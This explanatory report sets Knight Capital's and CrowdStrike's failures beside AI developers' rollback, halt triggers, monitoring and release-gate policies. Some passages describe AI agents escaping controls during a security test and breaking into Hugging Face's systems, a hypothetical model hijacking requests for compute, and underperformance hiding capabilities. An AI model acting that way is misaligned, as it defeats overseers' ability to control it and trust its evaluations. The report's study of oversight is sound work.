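A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, so the developer can replace it without visiting anybody's computer and can withdraw it quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that somebody had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reports that the company announced the same day that it had cut access.

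The order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic said it could not tell users apart by nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone, The News reported. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration this caused among cybersecurity and technology companies. With a more precise way to restrict access, Anthropic could have kept the models available to many of those customers.

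In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out more precise measures: a developer can block particular users, limit how often people use a model, remove a feature, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They also recommend that developers agree on fallbacks in advance with customers whose work is critical to safety. An emergency service, for example, might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

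An older model is not always a working substitute. Suppose a law firm's software sends whole 300-page contracts to a model, and the previous model can accept only 100 pages at a time. A rollback will break the software even if the older model is safe. Developers can expect more of this as customers build products around their models. *Deployment corrections* gives two early examples of withdrawals. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that customers rely on. They suggest that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service include exceptions for emergencies, so that developers don't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

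Rolling back a release can also restore out-of-date safety settings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists out-of-date safety prompts among the causes of failure in applications built on language models. It also notes that a fix may involve prompts, filters, stored memories or permissions to use tools, as well as the model. Suppose a developer updates a model on 1 May, then discovers a way around its safeguards on 10 May and blocks it with a filter. On 20 May the developer finds an unrelated fault and restores everything to the version of 30 April. This removes the filter, so the attack works again. If the developer keeps the filter but restores the old model, it may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

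The earlier model may share the fault, in which case, O'Brien and colleagues say, a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too. The fault may also lie in the software around the model, and restoring old weights will not fix that. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies companies' reported responses to real incidents, observes that the weaknesses behind AI failures often extend to data, operations and human oversight.

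Models that act on a user's behalf are harder still to roll back. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure, and that restoring an old prompt is not enough. If the new version has saved memories in a different format, the old one may be unable to read them. If it has changed records in other companies' systems, the developer may need to make further changes to cancel those out. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be undone even if the developer restores the previous model in a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The paper recommends identifying such actions before enabling a new version and controlling them more strictly.

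### Why published weights cannot be recalled

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A developer that later finds a dangerous fault can remove the download and publish a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working. O'Brien and colleagues say that the restrictions they propose are "largely unenforceable" for such models. The same is true if somebody steals the weights.

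CrowdStrike's customers wanted the corrected file and worked hard to install it. People who use a published model to plan a crime have no reason to install a correction and may prefer the faulty version. Even users with good intentions may never hear that a corrected version exists.

Cloud computing companies could help a little by refusing to host a model known to be dangerous. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of hardware, most of it in data centres these companies own, so refusing might stop a popular service built on the model. It would do much less to stop one person who needs a few answers and has a suitable computer.

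Publishing weights therefore calls for a stricter release gate than hosting the same model. A developer can also start with hosting, which is reversible, and publish the weights several months later. Months of use would reveal many common faults, though an attacker who knew publication was coming would have good reason to wait for it.

### What could trigger an automatic halt

Knight's router bought more shares than customers had ordered, which was a fairly clear sign of failure. A model has no single equivalent sign, but a developer could watch several measures.

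| Measure | What a sudden rise could mean | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Actions or spending per user request | An agent is stuck in a loop | Somebody has given it a long but legitimate task |
| Replies that the safety filter blocks | Users have found a way around the model's safeguards | A news story has prompted innocent questions about a dangerous subject |
| Replies that users mark as unsatisfactory | The model is giving irrelevant or corrupted answers | Users dislike a harmless change of tone |
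| Requests that get no answer | The serving software is faulty | A customer's own software is sending faulty requests |

The first of these is closest to the check Knight lacked, since it compares the system's output with its input. It is also easy to automate. If an agent normally makes 20 purchases or file changes for a request and has made 2,000, a program can pause it and ask the user whether to continue.

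User ratings need more care, because how quickly a limit trips depends on which responses the developer counts. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that begins hijacking requests from its users to get more computing power. About 15% of its responses are unrelated to the question in the first hour, rising to about 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit shuts off most access when 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. But people see only about a tenth of the faulty responses, because other software receives the rest. If the developer divides the complaints by all responses, the rate is at most 1.5% in the first hour and reaches 3% only when 30% of responses are faulty. If it counts only the responses that people see, the limit should trip almost immediately.

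In the scenario, the automatic halt does not apply to a small group of essential users, who continue to get irrelevant answers about 15% of the time. Those answers help the security team work out what is happening, but such exceptions leave the customers that a developer least wants to cut off exposed.

False alarms are the main reason not to halt a model at the first sign of danger. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. A filter catches nine of the ten but also flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. It will flag about 1,009 conversations a day, and fewer than 1% of those will be dangerous. A developer that shut down the model at every flag would do so about 1,000 times a day, almost always because of a harmless conversation.

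Blocking the one reply is much less disruptive. It is also the only response that can prevent some harms in time, since shutting down the model cannot retrieve a weapon design that a user has already received. O'Brien and colleagues recommend grading responses in this way, with a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for a shutdown.

The developer could then shut down the model only if the total number of flags is clearly abnormal. If the daily total varies only by chance, it will usually stay within about 60 of the average, so a day with 1,200 flags would be a strong sign that something had changed. But the number of dangerous conversations would have to rise from ten to about 220 to produce that total. Such an alarm could detect a trick for bypassing safeguards that has spread widely online, but not one careful person using the trick alone.

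### OpenAI's published plan and its 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations on severe risks, summarises an internal plan for AI safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe it is, and response teams investigate, contain the problem and look for the root cause. The framework does not say at what threshold OpenAI would halt a model, who may order a halt, or how the company would roll back a release.

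The internal plan may contain all of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reproduces a survey answer in which OpenAI said its response activities included escalation thresholds, named response leads and on-call staff. Publishing all the thresholds could help attackers stay just below them. But OpenAI could say who has the authority to stop a model, and how often it rehearses a rollback, without revealing much that attackers could use.

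OpenAI revised its monitoring after its agents escaped their intended controls during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In the revised system, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

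Under this OpenAI rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas Knight's router kept trading while staff tried to find out what was wrong. Pausing is better for a dangerous agent, provided that false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep taking the alerts seriously.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it would require frontier developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. Developers need this ability, but they also need to decide beforehand when to use it. Knight's staff, for example, could presumably have disconnected the router at any time.

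Thirty minutes is short compared with the day's warning OpenAI says it would have had before the Hugging Face break-in, but it would be far too long for a fault as fast as Knight's, which cost about $300 million in half an hour. To stop a fault that fast, the monitor would have to pause the agent before alerting staff. OpenAI says its goal for severe issues is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures".

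## What regulators, courts and investigators concluded

Knight's router had no automatic halt, although US law already required a similar control. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which came into force in stages during 2011, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that would take the firm past preset financial limits. The SEC could therefore judge Knight's controls against a written standard. No regulator appears to have judged CrowdStrike's controls this way by December 2026.

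### The SEC's findings on Knight

The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. Compliance therefore depends on how well the controls are designed, not on whether an accident happens. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since 14 July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the accident. On that finding, Knight would have been breaking the rule on 1 August 2012 even if the technician had copied the new code to all eight servers.

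| What the SEC required under the rule | What it found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Order controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they reached the router, but no adequate check on what the router sent out |
| Capital limits that block orders once the whole firm reaches them | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically |
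| A written description of the controls | A description that was still incomplete in the summer of 2012 |
| Controls on code deployment | No written procedure for installing code on the router or for retesting old code |
| Guidance for staff during an incident | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
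| An annual certificate of compliance from the chief executive | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight's customer interface and order management system both had controls against erroneous orders. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they correctly passed those controls. The errors arose later, inside the router. An AI developer that screens users' requests but not the model's replies has a similar gap.

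Some trading groups had limits, but the limits did not count orders that exchanges had not yet filled. For example, a group with a $2 million limit and $1.9 million of shares could send orders for another $5 million and still appear to be within its limit.

The SEC's findings about code deployment and incident response relied on the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to learn its scope from this order. Knight therefore learned some details of the standard from the order that penalised it. This criticism is weaker for the capital limits, the written description and the certificate, because the rule names all three.

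The SEC also called the violations willful. Under US securities law, a firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it doesn't know that it is breaking a rule.

### Reviews that looked only at existing controls

From August 2011, Knight had written procedures for reviewing its controls. A senior member of each business unit had to approve the work, and a compliance analyst was supposed to check it twice a year.

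The reviewers disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that controls existed. One procedure was supposed to make them judge whether the controls were reasonable, but it left out firm-wide capital limits and controls against duplicate orders, two of the controls that could have stopped the trading on 1 August.

A review like Knight's can find that every existing control works and still miss that the firm needs more of them. Suppose an auditor had submitted an absurdly large order and the system had rejected it. That would have been good evidence that the checks on incoming orders operated effectively, but it would not have shown whether the router could turn a normal order into thousands of unwanted trades. To find that weakness, the auditor had to start from a possible failure and look for a control that would stop it. When the SEC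 announced the case, Daniel Hawke, who led its Market Abuse Unit, said firms must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

The SEC thought that Knight, after a test-data accident cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, should have not only repaired the failed system but also asked whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. For nine months after the loss, a review planned from Knight's written description of its systems would have missed the market-making desk, where the accident had happened.

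In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have stated that the firm's controls and procedures did comply.

The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. The chief executive had not noticed it and believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error, and they too believed that Knight complied. All nine would have been willing to sign a correctly worded version, so correct wording alone would probably not have prevented the accident. Their signatures added little assurance because the reviews behind them had not examined how the router could fail. CrowdStrike's checks also added little assurance when they relied on one wrong count of the inputs.

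### The penalty, the consultant and later rules

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had lost in the accident, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it not to break the rule again. The penalty probably gave Knight little additional reason to avoid another such loss.

The order's requirement for an independent consultant was more demanding. Knight had to hire someone acceptable to SEC staff to review its software development, code deployment, order routers, capital limits and incident response. The consultant would send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Knight could propose alternatives to a recommendation, but if the two sides could not agree, Knight had to follow the consultant's recommendation.

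The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the changes and that its controls were now reasonably designed. Within 180 days of that certificate, the consultant had to complete another review, covering how Knight was carrying out the controls and checking that staff followed them. The SEC dealt with design before operation, which is sensible because a new control has no record to examine.

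Knight paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without the SEC staff's approval. The consultant also had to agree not to take other work from Knight during the engagement or for two years afterwards. These terms reduced the temptation to write a lenient report in the hope of future business. But the order did not require anyone to publish the reports, so the public can't use them to judge whether the repairs worked.

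The SEC proposed Regulation SCI, a broader rule on trading technology, in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and certain large trading venues, among others, to have policies for developing and testing their critical systems, and to report serious problems to the SEC. WilmerHale noted at the proposal stage that the rule would not cover brokers in general. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew that proposal in 2025. A broker's order router, the kind of system that failed at Knight, can therefore still fall outside the rule.

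FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, issued guidance on algorithmic trading in March 2015, with recommended practices for assessing risk, developing and testing code, and monitoring trading systems. The guidance covers software in more detail than the market access rule, which brokers must still follow.

### CrowdStrike's hearing, lawsuits and inquiries

The failure at CrowdStrike disrupted far more organisations than Knight's, but it has not led to a comparable official account of what went wrong.

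| Proceeding | Result | Did it decide whether CrowdStrike's release controls were adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee hearing, September 2024 | Sworn testimony and written answers | No |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's lessons, October 2024 | Advice to financial firms | No |
| Investors' lawsuit | A judge dismissed it in January 2026 | No, he ruled on whether the investors had adequately alleged fraud |
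| Passengers' lawsuit | A judge dismissed it in June 2025, and an appeal failed in May 2026 | No, he ruled on the reach of airline law |
| Delta's lawsuit | Some claims survived, and the parties were exchanging evidence in mid-2026 | Not at that stage |
| US Justice Department and SEC requests for information | Still open in mid-2026 | They had led to no published findings |
| US Transportation Department investigation | Closed in 2026 | No, it concerned Delta |

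At the House hearing, members could question Adam Meyers but did not test the software or examine a sample of release records. CrowdStrike had tested new sensor software in a realistic environment and released it in phases, but had done neither for content updates like the July file. Investors later alleged that Meyers had admitted that CrowdStrike did neither for software updates, which is too broad because it includes sensor software.

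The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, drew lessons from those firms' experience of the outage about depending on outside suppliers and keeping important services running. A bank can use these lessons to prepare for a supplier's failure, but the regulator did not assess how CrowdStrike had tested the file.

Investors sued on 30 July 2024, eleven days after the crash. *In re CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, summarizes their complaint. They alleged that chief executive George Kurtz had misled them in 2022 by saying, "We test more than anyone else." They also cited a statement on CrowdStrike's website that the company always used canary deployments for "new services". The statement could have been true of new services even if content updates went to every customer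 at once.

The investors also alleged that US government security standards required suppliers to test updates in a realistic environment and roll them out in phases, and that CrowdStrike had claimed to meet those standards. They pointed out that Kurtz and CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, had both held senior technology posts at the security company McAfee in 2010, when a faulty McAfee update also caused an outage. The investors said McAfee had not released that update in phases either.

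Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the investors' suit on 12 January 2026. He found that they had not adequately alleged that the executives had a motive to mislead or were severely reckless about the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026) notes that he did find they had adequately alleged that two statements were false or misleading. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that he had raised concerns about the company's statements on federal security requirements.

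Pitman ruled only on the investors' allegations. At this stage of a US lawsuit, a judge assumes that properly alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Pitman did not find that CrowdStrike's statements were false or that its testing was adequate. The investors then chose not to amend their complaint and did not appeal, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, so that case will not go to trial.

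CrowdStrike (2025) announced that the court had dismissed the passengers' case because federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims related to airline services. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the appeal judges upheld the dismissal with only the word "affirmed" and a reference to their court's rules.

Delta's lawsuit is the most likely of the three to produce evidence about the release process. The airline says it cancelled 7,000 flights and lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs, though it saved $50 million on fuel. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed Delta on 16 May 2025 to try to prove gross negligence. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, she noted Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have detected the error, but she had not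 yet heard the evidence.

She also allowed a claim of computer trespass but dismissed others, including the product liability claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain no claim could succeed. Getting past that stage is therefore weak evidence that Delta is right. The judge also suggested that the companies' contract might cap any damages.

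Gross negligence is hard to prove in Georgia, where it means a lack of even slight care. CrowdStrike can point to its validator, its stress test and its earlier successful releases. A court could decide that these amounted to slight care even if they were a poor way to test the July file. A win for CrowdStrike would therefore not show that its controls were well designed.

CrowdStrike filed its own suit against Delta on the same day, 25 October 2024, and blamed the airline's negligence for the excessive number of cancellations, Security Management reports. CrowdStrike said Delta had failed to modernise its computer systems. Delta's chief executive had said that the airline relied on Windows more than others did, according to Fortune (2024). These arguments mainly concern how long Delta took to recover, so CrowdStrike could be responsible for crashing the computers and Delta for some of the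 later cancellations.

The US Department of Transportation also investigated why Delta recovered more slowly than other airlines. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the department closed the inquiry. Because the inquiry was into Delta, its closure does not clear CrowdStrike.

In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) disclosed that the Justice Department and the SEC had asked about the outage and about how the company recorded revenue from certain customers, and said it was cooperating. A request for information is not an accusation, and the SEC's interest in a listed company's accounts is very different from its power over a broker's controls. The same report lists the dismissal of several further shareholder suits against CrowdStrike's officers and directors.

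CrowdStrike received no order like Knight's, probably more because of differences in the law than in the seriousness of the failures. As a registered broker, Knight was subject to a specific rule that required it to have controls, describe them, review them and certify them. No equivalent US rule covered content updates from a software supplier like CrowdStrike.

The outage has still cost CrowdStrike far more than Knight's penalty. By the end of April 2026, the company had recorded about $196 million in expenses related to the outage and associated matters, after insurance. That is a strong reason to prevent another crash, but outsiders can't use it to judge the company's repairs.

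The outside review of the sensor's code could have provided some of that evidence. So could the independent review of the company's quality process, from development to deployment, which CrowdStrike also promised in August 2024. No full report from either review appears to have become public by December 2026, though CrowdStrike had promised only to commission the reviews, not to publish them.

### "Could have prevented" and the problem of hindsight

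John Allspaw objected that an enforcement order cannot explain why people acted as they did. This is also an objection to hindsight. The SEC already knew about the loss when it wrote that a further check "could have prevented" it. After any accident, it is easy to think of a missing step that would have changed the outcome.

The SEC counted 97 warning e-mails to Knight staff but did not report how many other automated messages the same staff received that morning. The failure to read the warnings is hard to excuse if they were among 100 messages, but most people would probably have missed them among 20,000. The SEC also did not say how many times a technician had installed router code alone without a mistake.

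The SEC dated Knight's breach from 2011, so its case did not rest only on the accident. That is a good reply to Allspaw on whether the firm was to blame. One can also ask, for each proposed control, whether Knight had a reason to adopt it before August 2012.

An automatic limit on orders passes that test most easily, because the market access rule required one and a trading group at Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. A second technician's check also passes. It would have taken little effort, other groups at Knight had written deployment procedures, and the router sent orders straight to the exchanges. The argument about the e-mails is weaker because we don't know how many other messages arrived. Retesting the old code in 2005 would have been sound engineering, but the market access rule did not exist until 2010.

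This reply does not answer Allspaw's other question, which was why the technician thought the installation was complete. Knight would have needed to know this to design a check that worked. If the technician had relied on a faulty list of servers, for instance, a second technician using the same list might have made the same mistake.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis also consists largely of missing or faulty checks and their remedies, so it deserves the same scrutiny. The need for several of these checks was foreseeable. Programmers knew about bounds checks long before 2024, and CrowdStrike already ran the first instance of each type on real computers and staged its sensor releases. It was harder to foresee that a wildcard in field 21 would hide a fault in every test, but a rule requiring tests to use a specific pattern in every field would have exposed the fault even if nobody had predicted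 it.

CrowdStrike knew its own systems far better than an outside investigator could, but it had reasons to be careful about what it wrote. When it published the full analysis on 6 August 2024, investors had sued it a week earlier and passengers the day before. The investors later cited CrowdStrike's preliminary review as confirmation that the company had not done necessary testing. They also used Sentonas's public admission that "[we] got this wrong" to argue that the executives had known about the problem. A company that expects its statements to be used against it in court will find it safer to describe a missing line of code than to explain why managers accepted a risk.

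Aviation partly avoids this conflict by separating investigation from punishment. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The nearest US equivalent for cybersecurity was the Cyber Safety Review Board. It had published nothing on the CrowdStrike outage when the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

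### Using these documents to audit model releases

An auditor of model releases could start by asking what would stop the harm if a particular part of the product failed, a question Knight's reviewers missed. For example, if a safety filter stopped working, would another control block dangerous replies, and would anyone notice? The auditor should write down the possible failures before asking the developer for its list of controls. Otherwise the audit is likely to be limited to the developer's list, as it was at Knight.

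Knight's certificate shows why the wording of an assurance matters. "We have a process for testing models before release" describes only a process. An auditor should ask for a statement that someone with access to the release records could check, such as "Every change to model weights, system prompts and safety filters between 1 January and 30 June passed the required tests, except the four listed here."

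The terms for Knight's consultant are also worth copying, because a developer that can dismiss its auditor at will, or offer it a large consulting contract afterwards, has influence over the audit's result even if it never mentions either possibility.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis is most useful for its specific, dated repairs. The company's promise to test every new instance before release would be easy to audit with access to its records. An auditor could pick 30 releases at random and ask for the test results. Even if all 30 had passed, by the rule of three, up to about 10% of releases could still have gone out untested, or 400 of roughly 4,000 a year. With 300 clean records, that limit would fall to about 1%, or 40 releases. It would be better to have a computer compare the complete release and test logs and list every mismatch.

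An auditor could compare such logs with the sworn House testimony, in which Meyers said that staff had followed the company's process. If the logs confirmed this, the auditor should conclude that the process needed changing, because it had let the faulty file through.

Lawsuits are a poor source of conclusions about controls, but the complaints can suggest what to check. In their complaint, CrowdStrike's investors compared the company's public claims about testing with the way it released one kind of update. An auditor can do the same for an AI developer by listing each claim on its website about testing or gradual release, then asking which types of release the claim covers. If the developer advertises weeks of safety testing, the auditor should ask to see the testing records for the last system prompt edit as well as for the last new model.

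## Which model changes frontier developers' release rules cover

Frontier developers publish safety policies that set out when they will assess a model for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. The scope of each policy determines which model changes get the thorough check, as CrowdStrike's distinction between sensor software and content did for its updates.

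### What triggers an assessment

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes its main assessment, called a Risk Report, every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date and some models that only Anthropic uses.

When Anthropic releases a model between reports, the policy requires a separate analysis only if the company judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number or test for "significantly". A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides how to interpret the policy when it calls for judgement.

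A model can go out months before the next Risk Report, so the report is not a release gate. The policy comes closer to one by making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". An outsider can't tell from that wording whether adopting a new system prompt counts as a relevant decision.

OpenAI's rule starts from the change itself. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. A model at the High level in biology, for example, could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI lists examples of what the framework covers:

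- every frontier model that it plans to release
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including significant ones that only OpenAI uses
- significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or adding major features, if earlier reports no longer fit
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides.

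The last example is circular because evaluations are the main way to discover that an update has made a model unexpectedly capable, but the framework requires them only for models it already covers. A quick test of every update would solve this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes "lighter-touch" evaluations that the company "may from time to time" run, for example when it releases an updated model, but does not commit OpenAI to running them.

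A footnote in the Preparedness Framework further narrows which updates are covered. If a model has not reached the High level, versions that OpenAI makes from it by further training or compression will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This exemption is reasonable for models far below the threshold but riskier for those just below it. It should matter less as models improve, because it does not apply to versions of models already at High or above.

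OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. OpenAI promises to reassess a model subject to EU law if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

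According to SiliconANGLE (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case review for models that reach certain Critical Capability Levels, both before public release and before a large-scale internal rollout. In the review, the developers must show that they have identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind dates to 17 April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, says these trigger a "proportionate" assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical. This lets Google DeepMind catch a growing risk sooner, but its staff still have to judge what is proportionate and which rollouts are large. They also have to measure capability after any change that might raise it, or they won't know that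 a model has reached a new level.

### Nine kinds of change

The table shows how the wording of three of these documents applies to the parts of an AI product that a developer can change, and to two decisions about who can use the model. "Not named" means the document does not specifically mention the change as a reason for an assessment or report, though a general clause might still cover it.

| Change | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
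|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Covered in the next Risk Report; separate analysis if significantly more capable | Covered | Covered |
| Further training | Not named, but the next Risk Report covers the model | If capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | If capabilities change materially |
| System prompt | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Default effort | Not named | Not named | Not named |
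| Tools | Not named | If a significant new feature makes earlier reports inapplicable | If new integrations materially increase risk |
| Safety filters | Noteworthy changes go in a later Risk Report | If there is evidence that a safeguard isn't working | Not named |
| Serving software | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Internal deployment | If the risks significantly exceed those already reported | For significant agents and at certain danger thresholds | "In some cases" |
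| Publication of weights | Not named | If it makes earlier reports inapplicable | Not named |

Frontier developers' release rules cover new weights best. They are weakest on system prompts, default settings and serving software, which developers can change fastest. The pattern was similar at CrowdStrike, but some of the omissions are more serious than others.

The gap matters least for changes to a model's default effort. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses, so raising the default effort should not take users beyond what those tests covered. However, OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

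Editing a system prompt can make a model more willing to share what it already knows about virology, but it can't teach the model the subject. A test on a version of the model that almost never refuses measures what the model knows, so it can't detect a change in willingness. The developer also has to test whether the finished product, with its current prompt and filters, resists attempts to misuse it.

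Anthropic promises to keep its safety filter practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. If it loosens a filter the day after the date a Risk Report covers, the public might first read of the change about seven months later, because Anthropic can publish that report up to 30 days after the date it covers and the next one up to six months after that. The policy also calls for "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it doesn't require a particular test before a filter changes.

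These developers' policies concern catastrophic risks, but their ordinary release procedures may include internal checks that cover much more. For example, OpenAI tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, which its framework did not clearly require. Google DeepMind (2025) describes safety and security measures that it applies as part of standard model development, before a model reaches any critical level.

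A public commitment is more useful to outsiders than an internal habit, because a company can drop an unpublished check without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic must publish any change to its policy by the day the change takes effect and record what is different.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it tests operating effectiveness. A reviewer could confirm that every Risk Report came out on time without asking whether prompt edits need their own check, a gap much like the one in Knight's reviews.

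### What the law requires when a model changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

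OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, but the framework has no explicit test for which model changes are substantial under California law. The closest thing to one is its list of reasons for a new assessment under EU rules. Without an explicit test, California's attorney general would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken its own standard by releasing an update without a report.

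SB 53 is more specific about internal use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. The phrase "in some cases" in OpenAI's framework probably reflects this part of the law, since OpenAI uses similar wording about circumventing oversight.

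From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A duty to report incidents covers more model changes than a duty to assess releases, because it applies whichever kind of change caused the incident, but only after something has gone wrong.

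Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could usefully ask for a list of the year's changes that the developer judged too small to report, with the reasons, since published reports cover only the changes the developer considered important.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with updates in more detail, judging by how OpenAI applies it. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of three situations:

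- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

The exception for a planned release is the weakest of these. Plans slip, and customers may keep using the older model after the new one appears, so the older model's report could remain out of date. The exception for similar models can save a lot of duplicated work. A new model is probably fine if it is about as safe as one that passed a full assessment last month, but it may not be if the comparison is with an update that nobody fully assessed.

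### Why developers don't test every change fully

Full testing of every change would be impractical. The deepest evaluations in OpenAI's framework can include laboratory studies in biology and attempts by human experts to misuse a model. Suppose a full assessment takes one team two weeks, and a developer makes 20 changes a week. The developer would need 40 teams working at once, and most would be studying changes that have nothing to do with weapons, such as a new greeting.

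Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says this forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 it changed the trigger to six months of accumulated improvements from later training, or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of how far training has been scaled up.

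Anthropic also disclosed at the time that its latest evaluations in 2024 had finished three days late, and that some had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step before it answers (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said the delay had improved the evaluations. The missing techniques were the more serious lapse, because a model that performs below its real ability can appear safer than it is.

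A threshold for reassessment can miss a large change made up of many small ones. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when a single update raises its score on a test of dangerous capabilities by more than 10%. Ten updates that each raise the score by 2% would not trigger a reassessment, but together they would raise it by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22).

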